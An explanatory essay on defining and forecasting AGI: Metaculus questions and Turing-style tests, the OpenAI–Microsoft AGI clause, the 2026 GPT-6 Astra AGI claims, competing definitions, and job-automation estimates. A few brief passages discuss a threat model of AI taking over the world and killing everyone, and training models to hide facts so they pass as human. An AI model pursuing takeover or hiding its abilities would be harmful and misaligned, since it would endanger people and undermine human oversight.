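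The choice of judges matters even more. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then said which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they picked a model from Meta 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. If GPT-4.5 did as well with Loebner judges, it would have a 94 per cent chance of silver. If longer and more expert questioning cut its success rate with each judge to 20 per cent, its chance would be 18 per cent.

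Metaculus's administrators chose the stricter reading. They noted that judges in past contests had asked the programs Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test has to be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. Under that reading, the five-minute result does not meet the criterion. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that the brief chats in an earlier online game, "Human or Not?", could not expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning.

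The LessWrong post considers this the hardest of the four weak tests, because a judge who finds one weakness can keep asking about it. The post's author could usually identify a chatbot within two minutes, though that was in 2023. More capable systems can also reveal themselves by answering too well. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze prize in 2018, observed that a program that can give the exact population of Norway does not seem human. Many commercial chatbots also refuse dangerous requests in a recognisable way, so a judge can easily expose them by making such a request. A developer could probably train a model to withhold facts and refuse less conspicuously, but few customers would pay for a model that gives less information than it could.

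Forecasters may not share the administrators' reading of the Loebner test. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" was May 2029. At the end of that month, the median for the weak question was October 2027, even though a system must pass the Loebner test and three others to settle it. Anyone who thought the Loebner test was as demanding as the long test could not consistently give the weak question an earlier date. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many forecasters had an easier test in mind.

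### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the median date for each question on the day of each snapshot.

| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
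| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The median Metaculus forecast was that weakly general AI was 23 months away in January 2025 and 24 months away in June 2026. The forecast date had moved back by about as much time as had passed, even though AI systems improved rapidly during that period. Forecasters may have gradually noticed how little anyone was doing to run the remaining tests. That would explain the shift better than doubts about AI progress, although the medians alone cannot confirm it.

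The median forecast on the strong question swung more. On Metaculus it was April 2030 in February 2025 and had moved back to 2033 by that autumn. By early December 2026 it had returned to 15 April 2030, within two weeks of the February 2025 median, with most of that change coming after June 2026. Comparing only the first and last snapshots would suggest that opinion had barely changed.

Three early forecast dates have passed with the question still open. In 2023, according to the LessWrong post, forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of weakly general AI by July 2024. In January 2025 they gave the same chance by September 2025, and that September Metaculus showed the same chance by 10 January 2026. Three misses are unsurprising at those odds, since all three forecasts would miss about 42 per cent of the time even if they were independent.

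It is also too early to score those forecasts. The question resolves to the date when developers first publicly describe the successful system and its capabilities, which can be well before anyone judges that it qualifies. If a company described a model in 2026 and experts established in 2028 that it could pass all four tests, the answer could be 2026. This may explain why the cumulative probability in the October 2026 forecast reached 25 per cent at 23 September, a month before the snapshot. Some forecasters may have believed that a qualifying system already existed, although others may not have updated old answers.

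A test that nobody runs can keep a question open for years after the ability exists. Someone has to find Loebner-style judges, run an obsolete coding benchmark, or spend 100 hours of game time testing a model that people are using to write software. The rule that accepts a developer's statement makes this easier, but a developer would still need to test the system before making a confident statement. Metaculus has already had trouble with a criterion that depended on someone else's contest. Its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) drew five forecasters, and the site resolved it as ambiguous about a month after it opened.

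### The questions about the world five years after AGI

Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus gave these medians:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the world economy, per year | 7.4 per cent | 3.4 to 11.6 | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7 per cent | 17.7 to 55.6 | 28 |
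| People in extreme poverty | 6.5 per cent | 3.2 to 8.3 | 35 |
| Probability that humans are extinct | 1 per cent | – | 168 |

The most striking figure is the employment ratio of 39.7 per cent. About 60 per cent of American adults had a job in 2025, so that would mean a third of those jobs had gone without being replaced. Only 28 people contributed to this estimate, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI, and the middle half of their combined forecast ranges from a collapse in employment to a moderate fall. They also have little reason to update their answers, because Metaculus cannot score them until five years after an event that may be years away. The extinction question has a more basic defect, because nobody who correctly answered "yes" would be alive to get credit.

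These estimates depend on what counts as AGI. Metaculus lists Barnett's question, but not the weak question, under the heading "AGI Outcomes". This suggests that the five-year period begins when an AI passes Barnett's four tests, although a shared heading is only indirect evidence. If that is right and general AI arrives in April 2030, the employment forecast would refer to the spring of 2035.

A system that only just passed those tests seems unlikely to remove a third of American jobs by itself. It could talk convincingly for two hours, assemble a model kit, answer exam questions and solve programming puzzles. But passing the tests would not show that it could run a project for months, and the tests set no limit on its cost. One explanation for the forecast is that people ignored the tests and imagined a machine that can do any job, because the question's title says "AGI".

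The forecasters may instead have read the tests carefully but expected AI to keep improving. On another question, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people. Someone who expected a similar interval after general AI would forecast employment in a world that had already had superintelligence for more than two years. Both explanations lead to the same low figure for employment, so we cannot tell from the figure which kind of AI the forecasters had in mind. Metaculus could find out by asking one group about the world five years after a system passes the four tests, and another about five years after a system can do every office job.

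### Narrow tests and general ability

Critics object that both questions list short, narrow tasks, and that people quote the dates as if they were forecasts of AI replacing workers. Most paid work involves long projects, instructions that change and working with colleagues, and a system could pass every test on either list without being able to handle these. The wording of the weak question has added to the confusion, because at one time it called the qualifying system "an artificial general intelligence". The 2023 version refers only to an "AI system".

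Defenders reply that critics should judge the tests together. Holding a conversation, interpreting ambiguous sentences, doing mathematics and learning an unfamiliar game have little in common. If a single system can do all four, and its developers did not build it for those tasks, it can probably do many others too. Employers reason similarly when they take a history degree as evidence that someone could learn to manage a warehouse.

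This reply is weak because it relies on a condition about what the developers built the system for, which the criteria do not contain. A company could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT papers, Winograd schemas and recordings of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One network would then do all the tasks and could describe what it was doing, so it would satisfy the rule about unified systems. Its success would be little evidence of how it would perform on any fifth task. Even the 100-hour limit on learning the game does not clearly rule out earlier training on very similar games.

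The defenders' inference is therefore sound if a model's developers never thought about the Metaculus questions, but weak if they designed it to pass the questions' tests. A few unannounced tests would help to distinguish these cases, though they would give the question's judges more to decide. Some forecasters doubt that the strong criteria are enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, stood at 76 per cent in April 2026. It will resolve on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI, so it depends on one person's impression rather than on Barnett's narrow tests.

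The criteria can also date the arrival of AGI too late. An AI system that did most office work but could not control a robot well enough to build the car would leave the strong question open. If it also refused to pretend to be human, it would leave the weak question open too.

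## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and the AGI announcements of 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, the term "AGI" appeared in a contract between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, and billions of dollars could depend on it. The companies changed the terms several times, and in April 2026 they made their payments independent of technical progress. Five months later, OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era" and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI uses, announced that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a test for it.

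### How the contract defined AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording about AGI from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's 2018 charter and was based on "most economically valuable work". OpenAI had written that definition to explain its mission, not to settle commercial disputes.

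Under that definition, somebody has to judge how much paid work AI does better than people. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and it stood to gain from saying so. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one could help OpenAI in any renegotiation with Microsoft.

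A 2023 agreement, which the companies did not publish, reportedly defined AGI by profit rather than by work. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to those documents, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

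A sum of money is more exact than "most economically valuable work", but it measures earnings rather than the range of work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, such as a system that only places advertisements. A system that could do every office job might earn much less if several competitors sold similar ones and drove the price down. The reported wording also left room for argument because the condition was the ability to earn the money. Accountants can establish what a company has earned, but somebody would have to predict what it could earn.

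The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough for it to pay its early investors everything it had promised them. The figure came from a limit on those investors' returns, not from any theory of intelligence.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify what test the panel would apply or who would choose its members. In February 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but that definition was not public.

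Declaring AGI now had smaller consequences. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. It would still lose its exclusive rights at AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel of AI experts verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from the following year, puts that share at 20 per cent, so every $10 billion of revenue OpenAI earned before then would cost it $2 billion. OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so the panel would have been settling a financial dispute as well as a scientific question.

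The arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a new total cap. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so an announcement about AGI cannot cut them short. Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

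The new terms easily pass the clarity test because they depend only on revenue and the date. Few organisations have had a stronger reason than OpenAI and Microsoft to write a workable definition of AGI, yet they chose terms that don't require one. Their choice suggests that fixed dates are a better basis for payments between companies with opposing interests in whether AGI has been reached, though it doesn't prove that AGI can't be defined.

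### Brockman and Huang in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed when people would later say AGI had arrived. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come piece by piece.

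Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. At the start of 2026, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel. By September it would have had no effect on the payments, so Brockman could speak loosely about AGI without starting a dispute with Microsoft.

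Brockman came closest to a testable claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He described AGI as "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A polling company could test that by asking people what they would count as AGI and whether any system had reached it. But Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that only about 10 per cent of the public seem to know what the letters stand for, so most people may not have a threshold.

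OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results but did not use the term AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that they also left out GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable work. A GDPval score would have been the published result most relevant to the charter's definition of AGI, though its absence doesn't count against Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

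Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". His post credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with training Astra and promised that another 400,000 would come online next. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as a system that gets top scores on professional exams in many fields. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Huang also said in March that AGI had arrived, but defined it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post mentioned neither definition. The choice of definition matters because language models have done well on professional exams for years, while an analyst told Roytburg that the billion-dollar company was still "a hypothetical".

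Huang also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and had invested $30 billion in it in February, and his post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) sets out these interests and rightly adds that they do not make the claim false, but they are a reason to want a test that somebody else can run.

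### Several definitions applied to one system

A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with many of the tests researchers had already proposed, and noted that none is generally accepted. The table covers six definitions. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote one, and *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, gives another. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, bases his on learning. The fourth is a list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up for a bet. The other two come from OpenAI's charter and from *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester.

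| Definition | What it measures | What a system needs | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | performance against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | to beat half of them, for "competent AGI" | undecided; the level given to earlier models was "emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten mental abilities, with equal weight | 100 per cent, the level of a well-educated adult | undecided; GPT-5 scored 57 per cent |
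| Chollet | how efficiently a system learns new skills | nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on one such test |
| Marcus and Brundage | ten demanding tasks | eight of the ten | not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | economically valuable work | to outperform humans at most of it | undecided |
| Forrester | learning, collaboration and tool-building | to work within one domain under close supervision | yes |

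DeepMind's scheme grades systems separately on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them, rather than setting a single threshold. A system moves up a level as it beats 50 per cent of skilled adults, then 90 per cent, then all of them. Todd, writing before Astra's release, agreed that AI had not yet reached the "competent" level. He thought models were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days and at learning from long experience, and often failed at simple web navigation.

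Astra has probably closed some of those gaps, since it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. But the percentage of tasks a model completes does not show what percentage of skilled adults it would beat, so nobody can work out Astra's level from the score without human results on the same tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues' method produces a single number, which makes progress easy to follow but can hide a serious weakness. It weights ten abilities equally, so a system with full marks in nine of them and no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, even though it could not retain instructions from one day to the next. GPT-5 was near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but far below it in memory and in processing images and sound. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better with suitable software around it, but doubted it would reach 100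 per cent.

The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and on 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person.

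Both figures are defensible. The standard software tests every model under the same conditions. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves may underestimate the model's ability. A developer selling Astra would presumably supply the memory too.

ARC Prize itself said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence, and that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. If he is right, Astra also falls short of Chollet's wider criterion. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, doubts that a truly intelligent system would have to take in the entire internet first. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, not the data and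 computing used to train it, so a high score does not resolve his doubt.

Marcus and Brundage's list is demanding in a different way. It includes tasks many adults can do, such as mastering a new video game within hours and laughing at the right moments in a film, but also writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, which is fair for the screenplay. Marcus was also one of Hendrycks' co-authors on a definition that asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult. Most such adults would fail the Marcus and Brundage list, so he has supported two definitions that could classify the same system differently.

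Forrester's own standard is much lower. In August 2025, Forrester predicted that "competent AGI" would come first, sometime between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026 it announced that Astra qualified, even though it judged Astra to be just over the threshold on only two of its three criteria and thin on collaboration. DeepMind also uses the phrase "competent AGI", but for a system that outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Readers who saw only the phrase could easily think Forrester was saying that Astra had reached DeepMind's level.

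Some researchers use an even less demanding definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived when machines began to have language, which was several years before the announcements of 2026. He reasons that a model that can discuss anything is general even if it is not very good. Musser contrasts this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

Aguilera Briones attributes the conflicting verdicts to definitions that measure different quantities. For example, one AI system might be able to do a thousand jobs but be unable to learn another, while a second knows none of those jobs but can learn any of them in a week. A definition based on present performance favours the first system, and Chollet's favours the second. We could learn more about both systems by testing them further, but that would not settle which should be called AGI.

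Which system people are judging also matters. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when AGI Society wrote. AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The Metaculus questions have a rule about unified systems for the same reason.

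### Refine it, replace it, drop it or audit it

If the problem is a vague definition, an obvious remedy is a better one. A published score gives critics something to check, and Hendrycks and colleagues' method shows where and by how much a system falls short. Writing the criteria down in advance also makes them harder to change later. Forrester accuses critics of changing their criteria whenever AI improves, and because its own criteria date from 2025, anyone can check whether Forrester has changed them too.

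Refinement works well for tracking one kind of progress, but it has not led to an agreed definition. Aguilera Briones suggests a reason, using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Words such as "democracy" and "art" both describe and praise, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the word applies. "Intelligence" seems to be partly like this. The human standard is also less fixed than it looks. A reader commenting on Todd's article observed that a mathematician is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and more capable still with mathematical software.

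Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, would rather forecast the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population than AGI. She means AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power stations they need, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026, she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

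Cotra's best argument for her milestone is that it exposes disagreement. People can agree on "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining very different machines, but nobody is likely to misunderstand a claim that AI could run the world's chip industry alone by 2036. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. The milestone also suits her purpose, which is to study whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon stop working. She also considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work soon after that becomes possible, so anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her substantially.

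Cotra's milestone would also be hard to recognize, because she expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Even the clairvoyant of the clarity test would struggle, because she can read every newspaper from the real future but none from a hypothetical future in which everyone has died. The milestone would also come too late to help most people plan their careers, since an accountant could lose her job to AI long before robots can mine quartz and build chip factories.

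Todd's suggestions are more useful for forecasts about work. He would ask when AI will be able to automate coding, when it will be able to automate AI research, and when it will be able to do most remote work for no more than a skilled person costs. Another replacement for "AGI" is "transformative AI", which is defined by its effect on the economy.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* and want researchers to give up AGI as their field's overall aim. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, because the researchers, companies and journalists who use it disagree about which abilities matter and whom the technology should serve. Choosing a definition based on economic value, for example, is a political decision, even though it looks technical.

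They also think the promise of generality lets developers put off specifying what a system is for and testing whether it works under normal conditions. They recommend several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the related argument that AGI is not a useful milestone. They argue that no threshold of capability would bring sudden economic effects, because those effects depend on how organisations adopt the technology.

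Giving up AGI as a research goal is easier than getting everyone to stop using the word. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the public would lose one way of holding the company to that mission if it accepted that the term was meaningless. Altman's remark that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term resembles Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' view, but it has a different effect coming from someone whose company raised money on the promise of building AGI. Walsh similarly said that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to continue raising funds.

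The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a concept can be clear from far away and blur as we approach it, so the blurring of "AGI" does not show that the term never meant anything. In 2015 people could agree that no existing program was AGI and that a machine able to do everything a person's mind can do would be. They did not have to decide about a system that solves research problems in mathematics but needs help with a week-long errand, because no such system existed. This fits Brockman's account that OpenAI originally expected a moment everyone would recognise. Irving's argument is a good defence of the word as a direction for research but a poor defence of using it in a contract, where the parties need an answer at exactly the moment it becomes blurred.

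Aguilera Briones's audit of an AGI definition records who wrote it, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules. The strongest argument for such an audit is that a definition can be technically excellent and still be controlled by the company whose systems it is used to assess. If a government ties a law to AGI, a foreign firm could then decide when the law applies. Aguilera Briones calls the ability to avoid this "definitional sovereignty", and he insists that giving the decision to an unaccountable domestic ministry would be no better.

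The Microsoft contract shows that the audit is useful but not enough. Two companies with money at stake controlled the definition and changed the arrangements in private. The expert panel improved the certification because OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but outsiders still could not read the test or appeal the result. A law that depends on AGI would need both a good criterion and an independent judge, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. A forecaster can usually avoid the problem by naming a narrower event.

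### "AGI 2027" and the question of trust

The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), finds this odd in a report that grades its own predictions every year. The report marked two of its ten predictions from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

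One of the report's wrong predictions was that AI agents would account for more than 5 per cent of online sales at large retailers. Agents did start buying things, but they did not reach 5 per cent. Because the prediction included a number, readers could learn from the result that the trend was real but still small. "AGI 2027" cannot be checked in this way. At the end of 2027, one person will be able to say that AGI has arrived and another that it is far away, and the report will have no rule for choosing between them.

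Lee acknowledges that the prediction may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement, and that leaving out the definition could be honest when experts disagree, because the choice of definition largely determines the date. But such disagreement better justifies publishing two dates, each with its own definition, than one date with no definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead forecasts a specific event, when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. In April 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group published the calculation behind the change, so readers who disagree can find the assumption they dispute.

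There is a good argument, then, that an undefined claim deserves less belief, since no result could count against it. Whether people actually trust its author less is a separate question, and commentators often assume the answer. Siegler wrote that declaring AGI would not help with the growing public backlash against AI, which is plausible, but he offered no evidence that the declaration affected the backlash. The researcher Rebecca Johnson called the hype around Astra misleading, but her judgement of the claim does not show how the public reacted.

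Share prices are some evidence of how investors reacted, but they do not measure trust. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Roytburg suggests that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. An analyst gave her another explanation, that traders sell Nvidia to buy other AI shares. One day's prices are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Astra's release would have moved the shares even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

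The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates are a better guide, because they should rise if investors expect much faster growth. He cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who studied yields on long-term US government bonds when companies released major models. The average yield fell by over 0.1 percentage points and was still lower weeks later. Halperin thinks this suggests that investors have been disappointed. But the drop is evidence about what investors expected from the models, and doesn't show whether they trust what the companies say about AGI.

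To test the effect on trust, researchers could show some people a forecast of "AGI by 2027" and show others the same forecast with a written test for AGI. After the deadline, they could ask both groups how much they believed the same forecaster's next prediction. The written test might not increase trust, because a forecaster who includes one can clearly fail it, while a forecaster who doesn't can always claim to have been roughly right.

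## Estimates of how many jobs can be automated

A forecast about jobs needs a definition of an automatable job, even if it doesn't use the term AGI. In the best-known estimate, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) started from Frey and Osborne's scores and used the same threshold for high risk, but estimated 9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from Frey and Osborne's assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks.

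### From 70 occupations to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each American occupation and rates the abilities it needs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought all its tasks were automatable and 0 otherwise.

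A statistical classifier then extended these judgments to 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of American jobs. It relied on nine O*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. Frey and Osborne had picked these because they expected machines to struggle with handling objects in cluttered places, with creative work and with people. From the 70 labelled occupations, the classifier learned which ratings went with which label. It gave every occupation a score *f* and converted the score into a probability:

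probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*)).

A score of zero means a 50 per cent probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 means 70 per cent, which was the threshold for high risk. Occupations above that threshold employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010. Another 19 per cent worked in occupations with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, and 33 per cent in occupations with a probability below 30 per cent.

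Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern but not that they were correct, because a classifier trained on labels based on a mistaken belief about machines would reproduce the mistake and still do well on this test.

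At least one of those beliefs is now outdated. Frey and Osborne expected social intelligence to remain an obstacle to automation for a decade or two, and noted that chatbots had failed to fool judges at the Loebner Prize. By 2025, a language model had fooled people more often than not in Jones and Bergen's short Turing test.

### What the 47 per cent leaves out

Frey and Osborne gave no date for their estimate, writing only that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which depends on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so the figure does not account for new work and is not a forecast of net job losses.

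Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is the share of jobs in occupations they give a probability above 70 per cent of being automatable, so an occupation at 71 per cent counts in full and one at 69 per cent doesn't count at all. The share of jobs that their probabilities would lead us to expect to be automatable is instead the average probability across all workers. The sizes of the three risk groups imply only that this average is between 39 and 70 per cent.

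The clairvoyant in the clarity test would also have trouble judging this estimate. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that people can tell whether an occupation is automatable only once somebody has automated it. Every occupation that machines take over will therefore support the estimate, but because it has no deadline, an occupation that hasn't been automated yet can't count against it.

Other people tended to drop these qualifications when they repeated the figure. Even Arntz and colleagues, who criticised the estimate, described it as the share of people in jobs that computers could perform "within the next 10 to 20 years". Other researchers applied the American scores to European employment data and reported that 35 per cent of jobs in Finland and 59 per cent in Germany were at risk.

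### How the estimate fell to 9 per cent

Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title often do quite different work. They used an international survey of adult skills, in which workers reported their own tasks, to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with American workers' tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size. They then used that relationship to predict a separate probability for each worker.

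Only 9 per cent of American workers had jobs with an estimated automatability of 70 per cent or more. The average across 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with 6 per cent in South Korea and 12 per cent in Austria and Germany. The German figure is about a fifth of the 59 per cent that other researchers had estimated using occupations alone.

Frey and Osborne, for example, gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues considered group work and face-to-face contact hard to automate, and found that only 24 per cent of these clerks could do their jobs without either. Retail salespeople had a 92 per cent probability of automation, but only 4 per cent of them worked without either.

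A follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), isolated the effect of assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. It found that, with everything else held constant, allowing tasks to differ within an occupation cut the American figure from 38 to 9 per cent. The two famous estimates are 38 percentage points apart, so this change accounts for 29 of those points and other differences between the studies account for the remaining nine.

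However, some of the fall from the higher figure to the lower one may reflect the statistical method rather than a more accurate estimate. When a model predicts imperfectly, its predictions cluster closer to the average than the scores it was fitted to, so fewer of them will pass a threshold as high as 70 per cent, even if tasks within each occupation hardly vary. Both estimates also rest on the same 70 labels, so if the experts of 2013 misjudged what machines would be able to do, both are wrong.

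Researchers also disagree about the more basic question of whether a job has to keep its present tasks. Most retail salespeople talk to customers, but an online shop can sell the same goods without that conversation. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for such simplification when they labelled occupations. They gave the example of a warehouse firm that put bar-code stickers on the floor to simplify robot navigation. A survey of what workers do today can't show which of their tasks an employer could eliminate by reorganizing the work.

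### Ten occupations with ten tasks each

Suppose an economy has ten occupations, each with the same number of workers and ten equally long tasks, and machines can do five of the ten tasks in every occupation, or 50 per cent of all tasks. If a job counts as automatable when machines can do at least half its tasks, 100 per cent of jobs are automatable. If machines must be able to do more than that, whether six tasks or all ten, no jobs are.

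The result also depends on how the automatable tasks are spread across occupations. The right-hand column below shows an economy in which machines can do every task in five occupations and none in the other five.

| | Half the tasks in every occupation | All the tasks in half the occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines can do | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Automatable jobs, if half the tasks suffice | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
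| Automatable jobs, if machines must do every task | 0 per cent | 50 per cent |

So if AI can do half of all work, the share of jobs that can be automated could still be anything from none to all. In the right-hand economy, the rule for counting a job as automatable makes no difference, because every job can be automated either completely or not at all. Frey and Osborne's results look more like that economy, with most jobs close to one extreme. Arntz and colleagues' estimates put many jobs closer to the middle, where the threshold matters much more.

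### Exposure to language models

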